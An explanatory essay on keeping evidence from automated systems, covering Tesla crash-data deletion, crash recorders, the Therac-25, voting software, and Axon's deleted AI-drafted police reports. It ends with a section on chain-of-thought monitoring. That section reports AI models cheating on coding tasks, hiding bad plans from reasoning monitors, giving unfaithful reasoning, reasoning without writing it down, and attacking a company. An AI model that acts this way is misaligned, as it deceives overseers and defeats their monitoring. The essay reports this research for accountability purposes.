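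The inquiry now also covers Tesla's decision to remove radar. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded the emails, test records and safety assessments behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but its contents are not public and the title alone is weak evidence. If Electrek is right, design records could matter more to this case than any sensor reading from the cars.

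### Who was in control

A street camera can show a car leaving the road but not whether a person or a program was steering. That fact exists only inside the car, so it disappears unless the car records it.

When a system's state is recorded matters as much as whether it is recorded. In the 16 crashes that NHTSA described in 2022, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds before impact. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second, so a surprised driver would have almost no chance to react after Autopilot gave up control. A log that recorded only the state at impact would still often show that the driver was in control.

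NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of switching Autopilot off to shift the blame. A system that disengages when it can no longer handle the situation would also switch off shortly before a crash. Tesla says its published safety figures count any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within 5 seconds before impact. NHTSA's 2026 request covers crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds beforehand. Either rule can be applied only if the car stored the history of its changes in control, not just the final state.

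Control of a car can also be divided between the driver and the software. NHTSA's 2024 review covered 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 111 of them, the driver appeared to have turned off the automatic steering by accident, by moving the wheel, while the automatic speed control stayed on. The software was then controlling the speed, and quite possibly nobody was steering. The agency examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 had happened less than 5 seconds after the driver overrode the steering. It set aside another 131 crashes as indeterminate, about 14% of the total, including four fatal ones.

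A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows the value of recording the driver's inputs separately from the state of the automation. A Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction where the road ended and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a resident. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD), but data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A log containing only "FSD engaged" would have supported his account. Security cameras recorded the car's path but could not show the pedal. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

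The public may not be able to see even a good record. After a fatal crash in Clute, Texas, police suggested that the driver had suffered a medical episode, while Tesla's federal filing listed the automation as "verified engaged". Electrek reported that Tesla had redacted the details that might reconcile the two accounts.

### How a DSSAD works

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records whether the human or the automation was in control. UN Regulation 157 requires one in cars with an automated lane-keeping system, which takes over the driving in certain conditions, mainly on motorways. The text published by MarkLines, an automotive information service, states that the driver can override the system at any time. Control may therefore switch between them several times on one journey. Doherty (2021), who co-chairs the UN working group on these recorders, explains in *IWG on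 EDRs/DSSAD* that the group wants the data to help establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver.

The DSSAD is an event log, so it adds an entry whenever something relevant happens and does not need a crash to trigger it. The entries include:

- the driver switching the system on or off, or overriding it by steering, braking or accelerating
- the system asking the driver to take over, and its reason
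- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver has not responded
- a detected collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The data must survive a severe crash, and the manufacturer has to protect them against tampering. The EU's published text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, also lists a test to check that the driver can activate the system only if the DSSAD is operational. This is a strong rule because it prevents the car from taking control when it cannot record who is driving. A retailer could apply it to a refund agent by blocking payments whenever the log stops working.

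The log preserves the order of events, so it can show that the driver took over before the collision, but its one-second timing cannot reliably show whether the gap was half a second or a second and a half. It also contains no video or distances, so it can help establish who was driving but reveals little about why the car hit something. According to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party that oversees these rules agreed that the main purpose of the logging requirements was to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control. Others may still use the data to decide liability.

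None of this would have covered the Tesla crashes above. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) count as driver assistance, so the human is legally responsible for driving throughout. Users of these systems also seem the most likely to be confused about who is in control.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a list of handovers, along with continuous data around a collision or a serious risk of one, covering the car's movement, the automated system, the surroundings and the driver's actions. Including risky events that end without a crash should preserve some of the near misses that American crash recorders lose.

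The UN has been preparing rules for automated driving systems in general. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on a dataset meant to serve both safety monitoring and incident investigation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, by early 2026 the working group had moved its DSSAD guidance into annexes of the new rules and had two items left to settle before June. Sweden asked whether the UN would update Regulation 157 to match. Otherwise, cars approved under that regulation could keep less detailed records than cars approved under the new rules.

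### The Therac-25

A DSSAD entry comes from the car whose software may be in dispute, so if the software wrongly registers that the driver has taken over, the log will contain the same mistake. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, shows how serious such errors can be. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. The standard account is Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

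The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which required a much stronger beam and a metal target in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, separate circuits that shut off the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The software failed to handle the fast correction, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. It also indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose. The patient had received roughly a hundred times the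 intended dose, and later died.

The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator, who remembered what she had typed, until they could produce the error at will. The error depended on how fast she typed, and a log of keystrokes with times would have given evidence of this after the first accident. Leveson and Turner recommend building audit trails into such software from the beginning.

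The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks stopped the beam, so the error hurt nobody. The interlocks sometimes blew fuses, which was a physical sign that something had gone wrong, although nobody at the time recognised it as evidence of a software fault. When the manufacturer left the interlocks out of the Therac-25, it removed both the patients' protection and a sign of failure that did not depend on the software.

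### Voting machines and software independence

Electronic voting machines without paper have a similar weakness. In a 2006 congressional election in Florida decided by 369 votes, the machines in Sarasota County recorded no vote in that race on about 18,000 ballots. Later studies found no evidence that the machines had malfunctioned, and a confusing screen layout probably caused most of the missing votes. But the machines produced no paper record for voters to check, so a recount could only reread the same electronic memory. It could not reveal an error made when a machine first stored a vote.

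Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a general test in *On the Notion of “Software Independence” in Voting Systems* (2006). A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election's outcome. Paper ballots checked by voters can meet the test because officials can count them by hand. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again.

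The test also works for AI systems if it is applied to each fact separately. In the Keller case, the bank statement passes as evidence that 9,000 dollars went to Martin, because an error in the agent or the retailer's software cannot alter the bank's records. The agent's summary of what it did fails, because whatever misled the agent may also make the summary wrong. A log kept by separate software that relays the agent's requests falls in between. The model's mistakes do not affect it, but bugs in that software can, and the agent must have no way to edit it.

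The test works less well for establishing why an agent acted. Voters can check the paper record against the choice they meant to make, but nobody outside a model has comparable knowledge of its reasons. The model may also do part of its reasoning without writing it as text.

An independent channel also helps only if somebody checks it. In a mock election, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues (2020) programmed the voting machines to change one vote on each printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of participants reviewed their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. An employee who approves dozens of refunds a day may well do no better.

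## Records deleted after use: Tesla's crash data and Axon's draft police reports

The Therac-25 kept no log of keystrokes, and the voting machines in Sarasota County printed no ballots. Other products create evidence and then delete it as part of their normal operation. Tesla's cars delete some of their crash data after sending it to the company. Draft One, a tool from the American company Axon that drafts police reports, deletes its drafts once an officer has finished with them. Whether investigators can still get the evidence depends on who holds the remaining copies, and whether they can find them and will hand them over.

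### The crash at Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home in Florida with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. He had manually accelerated to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the Tahoe.

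McGee admitted that he had been distracted, and he settled with the victims separately. In their case against Tesla, the victims argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that kind of road and did too little to keep drivers attentive. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the same journey as the crash. A strikeout disables Autopilot after repeated inattention, but only until the driver next puts the car in park. To decide how much Autopilot had contributed to the crash, a court would want to know what the car had detected and which warnings it had given.

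### What the car did with its record

When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally packs this information into a compressed file, the "collision snapshot", and sends it to the company wirelessly. Tesla can turn the file into an augmented video that shows what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a commentary on the trial transcript, McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes of the impact. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy.

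Unlinking a file removes its entry from the computer's directory but leaves the contents in place until the computer reuses the space. An expert can often recover the contents if nobody has used the computer since. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report testimony that Teslas routinely unlink data after a crash, so nobody at the company had to order it. But this left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could open without expert recovery.

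The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, Corporal David Riso, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to write in it. In June 2019, Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre: the media control unit, which runs the central screen, and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and said the data was corrupted.

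The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, explained that switching it on starts automatic processes, including software updates, that can put deleted data at risk. Tesla withdrew the technician's account after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data that day. The Highway Patrol kept both computers for the next five years.

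### The search and the recovery

Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. From May 2023 the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's explanation of what went wrong. Tesla's system normally adds each incoming snapshot to an index under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer. It then unpacks the files and distributes them across the company's servers, where a second index lists them by trip. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but it found no snapshot through either index and concluded that the car had never sent one.

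At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already handed over. That August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. They also brought in a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He says Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, which he thought was likely to destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the data.

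In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy of the unit's memory, which included the deleted data. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that it had held the snapshot since before the lawsuit began.

In the augmented video made from the recovered data, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. A car travelling at 62 mph covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that logs Tesla had produced late included two minutes of radar data, which showed the radar picking up the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly 4 seconds away. If so, the radar detected the Tahoe about 2 seconds earlier than the video shows.

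Both sides used the recovered data at trial. Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) counts one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including a warning that the car would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Electrek points out that the data contained no "Take Over Immediately" alert and that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. These accounts can all be true, but nobody could have checked any of them properly without the data.

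### Negligence or concealment

Tesla admits that it had the snapshot when it told the plaintiffs and the court that it did not. Its reasons are in dispute. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the file from the company's servers, and that Tesla had steered Riso away from asking for it. Electrek goes further and accuses the company of lying and deliberately misdirecting the police, but it infers much of this from the sequence of events.

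Judge Beth Bloom considered the plaintiffs' allegations in April 2025, using depositions and written arguments. She was not persuaded that Tesla had "willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the snapshot. She refused to penalise Tesla by deciding the case, or the question of whether the car was defective, in their favour. By then the plaintiffs had the evidence, and the trial was three months away.

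According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. This was the most troubling evidence for Tesla, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that Tesla had the data on its servers all along. Someone may have deleted the original package or its index entry while the unpacked files survived elsewhere, but this is a guess. Tesla maintains that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed the data had never been deleted.

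Smith called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden data that helped its defence. That argument has some force, but if Tesla expected the data to help, it also had good reason to search harder. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, claimed that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. Good evidence of this would make an innocent search failure much less plausible, but a lawyer's assertion is not enough. Negligence is the safest conclusion from the public evidence. A missing index entry could explain the failed search, but not the technician's mistaken sworn statement or the engineer's testimony about a deletion.

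### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

Tesla argued that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. It said Bloom had ruled during the trial that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but had still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes two specialists with no role in the case, the lawyer Mike Nelson and the engineer Philip Koopman, who instead emphasised Tesla's marketing, its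 weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to restrict where Autopilot could operate.

Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. They want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or roughly $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

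The same Electrek article mistakenly states that the trial judge in this case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Florida state judge imposed those sanctions in a different lawsuit, because Tesla had repeatedly failed to produce documents about vehicle testing. Bloom, the federal judge in this case, did not find that Tesla had acted willfully.

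### Who holds the last copy

When one party has the only usable copy, the evidence reaches a court only if that party keeps it, finds it and hands it over. Bloom found that Tesla kept the snapshot but did not look for it carefully enough. More backups on Tesla's servers would not have solved this, because the same faulty search could have missed them too. The plaintiffs could prove the file existed because police had the remains of another copy.

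Luck played a large part in this. After a serious crash, insurers often write the car off and sell it for salvage. Nelson told Insurance Journal that in some of his cases the car's parts ended up across North America, so he advises owners to ask the insurer to hold the car until someone has established what happened. Koopman, drawing on similar investigations, described a small memory card inside the main computer with data that can go back to the day of purchase. The data is difficult to extract because its format is proprietary. He recommends that nobody touch the computer and that someone document who has had the card at every stage.

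Recovery of this kind may be getting harder. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today. There is a legitimate reason to lock down a car's computer, since a thief or stalker could misuse the location history stored on it. But unless owners and investigators have lawful access, stronger security also makes them more dependent on the manufacturer. The US rule on commercially available reading tools covers event data recorders but not the collision snapshot.

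### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Its Draft One software uses a variant of ChatGPT to write a draft report of an incident from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's camera. The draft includes bracketed placeholders where the officer can add observations. The officer is supposed to correct mistakes before signing a statement that the report matches what he or she remembers. The officer can then copy the text into the department's records system.

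In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found from user manuals and public records that Axon's Draft One did not save the AI's original text for a police report or any version between that and the finished report. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The body-camera recording and the finished report remain, but neither shows which words came from the software.

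At a roundtable about the product, Axon's senior principal product manager for generative AI said that deleting the drafts was "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. American prosecutors have to give the defence certain evidence, and somebody may have to find, review and hand over each additional draft. This is a real burden, but it exists because a draft may contain something the defendant has a right to see.

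### What a defence lawyer can no longer test

Suppose a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture. Draft One does not process video, so the officer may have added the gesture from memory, or the software may have inferred it from what people said. A defence lawyer could quickly find out by checking the original draft. If it has been deleted, she has to rely on the officer's memory of who wrote the sentence, perhaps a year and several hundred reports later. EFF raises a similar worry that when people say "yeah" only to show they are listening, a report could present it as agreement or even a confession.

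She can still compare the report with the body-camera recording. The comparison may reveal an error, but it will not show whether the AI or the officer made it, or whether the officer corrected ten other errors in the draft or accepted the text almost unread.

Draft One can also make a match between the report and the recording weaker evidence. A report that an officer writes from memory is largely independent of the recording, so each supports the other when they agree. Draft One writes from the recording's audio, so agreement may show only that the software transcribed the words correctly. What the officer adds from memory is still independent evidence, but once the draft is deleted, nobody can reliably separate those additions from the software's text.

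EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts an earlier report could blame the AI, and that the missing draft makes that claim hard to disprove. The missing draft can also hurt an honest officer, who cannot prove that the AI wrote the contradictory sentence even if it did. Running the software on the same audio again would not resolve the question, because a language model can produce different wording each time.

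Deleting the drafts also deprives police chiefs of information. Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around safeguards at least three times. The safeguards were meant to stop officers from submitting drafts unread. A department that kept the drafts could look for reports submitted without changes, count the errors that officers corrected, and see whether those errors were getting rarer.

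### Axon's answers and the new laws

According to EFF, Axon promotes Draft One's audit log as its main transparency measure. The log records that an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but it contains none of the draft's text. Under the test that Nian and colleagues propose, a rule that officers must correct the AI's mistakes would fail, because no one could tell from this log whether officers had followed it, even if the log listed every request.

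The log is also hard to search. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list the reports its officers had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires each one to carry a disclosure that staff could search for. When Frederick's police struggled with a similar request from a journalist, an Axon representative told them that Axon itself tracked which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for them.

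Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody requires officers to save every draft of a report they type themselves. The comparison is reasonable for the officer's own revisions, since keeping all of them would be intrusive and not very useful. It does not work for the first draft, which Axon's software writes. As EFF argues, the software's text and the text the officer approved could count as two separate records.

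California's legislature sided with EFF on this point in 2025 by passing SB 524. The law requires police to disclose on a report when AI wrote all or part of it, and bars vendors from selling or sharing the information that police feed into the software. Departments must also keep the first draft. The version of the bill that EFF described in July 2025 required them to keep it for as long as they kept the final report. Draft One did not save the first draft at the time, so California departments could lawfully use it only if Axon changed that.

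Utah's SB 180 requires police reports written with AI to carry a disclaimer saying so and the officer's certification that the report is accurate. A defence lawyer in Utah can learn that AI was involved but may have no way to tell which sentences it wrote. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have avoided the problem by refusing any police narrative produced with AI.

### Reasons for deleting, and small changes that would keep the evidence

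Tesla had an ordinary engineering reason to delete the car's copy, since video takes up limited memory and many devices clear a file once a server confirms that it has arrived. That reason is weak after a serious crash, because a car whose airbags have just deployed is unlikely to need the space soon. According to Electrek, the file was called "snapshot_collision_airbag-deployment.tar", so the software already had the information it needed to make an exception. Tesla could have locked the snapshot in memory, as event data recorders must do with their own data.

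The car could also have given its owner a receipt with the file's name, the time of the upload and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. Moore found the name and checksum in the Autopilot computer, along with the file's location on Tesla's server. If the family had had these details in 2019, Tesla could hardly have concluded that the car had sent nothing. The family could also have used the receipt to check whether the file Tesla eventually produced was the one it had received from the car.

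For more than five years, automatic deletion gave Tesla control over what the police and the victims could learn, whether or not anyone intended this. It is less clear whether the company benefited, since it had to pay for the data recovery, and a person familiar with its thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

Storage is a weak reason for Axon to delete drafts. A 1,000-word draft takes up about 6 kilobytes, so Palm Beach County's 3,000 drafts would need about 18 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of body-camera video. Privacy is a better reason, and the product manager mentioned concern about extra copies "floating around". But the recording and the final report contain most of the same personal details, and police departments keep both. Police customers and prosecutors, whom he also mentioned, gain the most because they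 have less to disclose. Axon also gains, because the deleted drafts would have shown how often its software makes mistakes.

Axon's deleted drafts are also harder to recover than Tesla's crash data. According to the product manager, Axon never stores the draft in the cloud, so there is no server copy that a court could order the company to produce.

Draft One could instead save its output automatically with the source recording, the time and the version of the AI model. It should save every draft the officer requests. If a law requires only the first to be kept, an officer could generate a second, base the report on that, and leave the defence comparing the final text with the wrong draft.

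## Intermediate reasoning that is hidden, discarded or never written down

A language model's chain of thought, like the first drafts that Draft One deleted, is text that software produces on the way to a result, and the company running the software decides what happens to it. In the Keller case, the chain of thought was also the only record that could distinguish an oversight from a knowing guess. An investigator can lose this evidence in three ways. The model's provider may keep the reasoning but show outsiders only a summary or an encrypted copy, the reasoning may never be stored, or the model may reason inside its network without producing text. A court order can recover only reasoning that the provider has kept.

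A readable chain of thought is also useful for safety while a model is running. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one OpenAI model to read another's chain of thought. This could catch cheating on coding tasks far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even though the model doing the reading was weaker. In July, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and others published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. It describes readable reasoning as an unusual but possibly fragile opportunity for safety. It therefore recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a reader can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or actions.

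### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid its raw chain of thought from users. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company did this mainly to protect the reasoning from "supervision pressure". If customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to train the model to keep it polite and free of anything embarrassing. Such training rewards the text for how it looks, so a model may learn to carry out a bad plan without writing it down. Baker and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning.

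Pachocki's secondary reason is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on copied output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety too.

Supervision pressure is a good reason to hide raw reasoning from customers. It is a much weaker reason to withhold it from an investigator who reads a single run after someone has been harmed, because that creates no pressure unless the developer then trains on what the investigator found. A confidentiality order would address most of the concern about distillation. Outside investigators read raw reasoning after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026.

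Hiding the reasoning text also doesn't guarantee that nobody trains on it. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, and after investigating, it concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence good enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. An investigator reading one of these models' traces would still want to know about the grading, which the trace itself cannot reveal.

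Most customers receive a summary instead. In the Keller case, the raw text might read "two customers match, choosing Martin to finish the task", while the summary reads "identified the customer and issued the refund". Nothing in the summary is false, but it omits the key fact that two customers matched. Summaries can also be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model before its release, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

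Even invited testers may not get the raw chain of thought. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that also tested Astra, had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the chain of thought of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should give third parties this access and publish four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them discloses all four.

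Some providers send the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with its next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The retailer would then hold a copy that only the provider could decrypt. A court could compare that copy with whatever the provider handed over, but only if the retailer had saved it and the provider still had the key.

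### Reasoning that nobody stores

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an English token is about 4 bytes. A 10,000-token chain of thought is therefore about 40 kilobytes, and a million of them would fit on a cheap memory card. Storage cost is a weak reason to discard a chain of thought, as it is with Axon's drafts. Privacy affects how long the whole trace should be kept, not just the chain of thought.

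Developers build agents to deliver a result, so the software often has no further use for the reasoning behind earlier steps and may drop it from the context to save space. Nobody can regenerate that reasoning later, because running the same model on the Keller file again produces only the reasoning of the new run.

Reasoning is also becoming harder to distinguish from other text. Pachocki notes that models increasingly mix it with messages to people and other AI systems, and with tool use. A retailer that saved only the text labelled "reasoning" could miss a decisive remark in a message between agents or in a code comment.

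### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary language model has a fixed stack of layers, each of which performs one round of calculation. To choose the next token, the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers, called its internal state, and passes them through the stack once. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack. Later tokens can draw on some of the earlier calculations, but a chain of dependent steps longer than the stack has to pass through a written token. A model with 64 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform 64,000 rounds of calculation in sequence, but it writes a token after every 64.

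Recurrent depth means passing a model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Models built this way are also known as looped transformers. They work as follows:

1. The model reads the input x, which is all the text so far, and forms a starting state h(0).
2. A block of layers, f, calculates a new state from the old state and the input: h(1) = f(h(0), x).
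3. The same block runs again on its own result. In general, h(k+1) = f(h(k), x), and the model writes no word between passes.
4. After K passes, the final layers turn h(K) into one token. The states in between are overwritten unless someone has arranged to save them.

Suppose the refund agent has to notice that two customers are called Keller, compare their addresses with that of the returned kitchen, and pick one. A model that does this in text writes a line for each step, so a reader can see whether it skipped the addresses. If a looped model does these steps between two tokens, the reader sees only the instruction to pay Martin.

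An operator could save the intermediate states, but they are far larger than text. If a state consists of 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, four passes produce 80 kilobytes per token. A run of 10,000 tokens would take up 800 megabytes, compared with 40 kilobytes for the written words. A judge would also need an expert and interpretation tools to understand the saved numbers, and those tools are still immature.

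Even without looping, any network does some reasoning between tokens that doesn't appear in the text, and a larger or better-trained network does more. Recurrent depth adds a setting that can increase this hidden reasoning without enlarging the network.

### When a chain of thought counts as evidence

A chain of thought is good evidence of why an agent acted if four things are true:

- The model produced it before the action.
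- It influenced the action.
- It is complete enough to include what matters.
- Someone preserved it in its original form.

Models generate text in order, so in an intact log, reasoning that appears before a tool call was written before it. But the action may already have been determined before the model wrote any of that reasoning. The Astra system card describes asking the model a trivia question and telling it to think about anything but the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, which had nothing to do with the answer, and then answered correctly.

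AISI measured how much Astra can do without writing anything down. It used competition mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong student would need, and estimated the difficulty at which a model that must answer immediately solves half of them. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's estimate might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's later results, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for the models tested before it. Times for mathematics problems and office work are not directly comparable, but a clerk would need only a minute or two to choose between two customers called Keller, so a model at this level probably wouldn't need to write anything down to do it.

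Research on faithfulness examines whether the text influences the action. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In the standard experiment, researchers change something in the prompt, see whether the answers change, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the cause. Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged example questions so that the right answer was always "A". Models then chose "A" more often on new questions and gave other reasons for it. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

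Astra shows the same fault in one of OpenAI's tests, which uses health questions and a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented them as independent. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and a log that kept only the reasoning would have missed those acknowledgements. The shift is visible only across many answers, so an investigator could not tell from a single trace whether the patient's opinion had changed the outcome.

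A chain of thought is still useful evidence despite these results, but an innocent explanation in it deserves less weight than a damaging one. If the refund agent wrote that it was guessing, it is hard to see why it would write that unless it was. If it wrote that it had checked the address, an investigator should look for the database query that would prove it.

### How much gets left out

Completeness is the hardest of the four conditions to establish, and OpenAI has published several studies that bear on it. One of them, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. One model, the monitor, read what another model had produced and answered a question about it. In some tests, the monitor had to judge whether a planted hint had affected the answer. In others, the problems had only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had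 to identify which steps the model had taken. In a third group, it had to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduces a score that OpenAI calls g-mean². It is the share of real cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0.

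In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Scores were very low on one of the tests of sycophancy, where a model bends its answer to please the user. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined.

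The study also found that customers can get better evidence by using more computing power. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this requires a "monitorability tax". A retailer that turns down its agent's reasoning effort to save money therefore also reduces the evidence it keeps, probably without realizing it.

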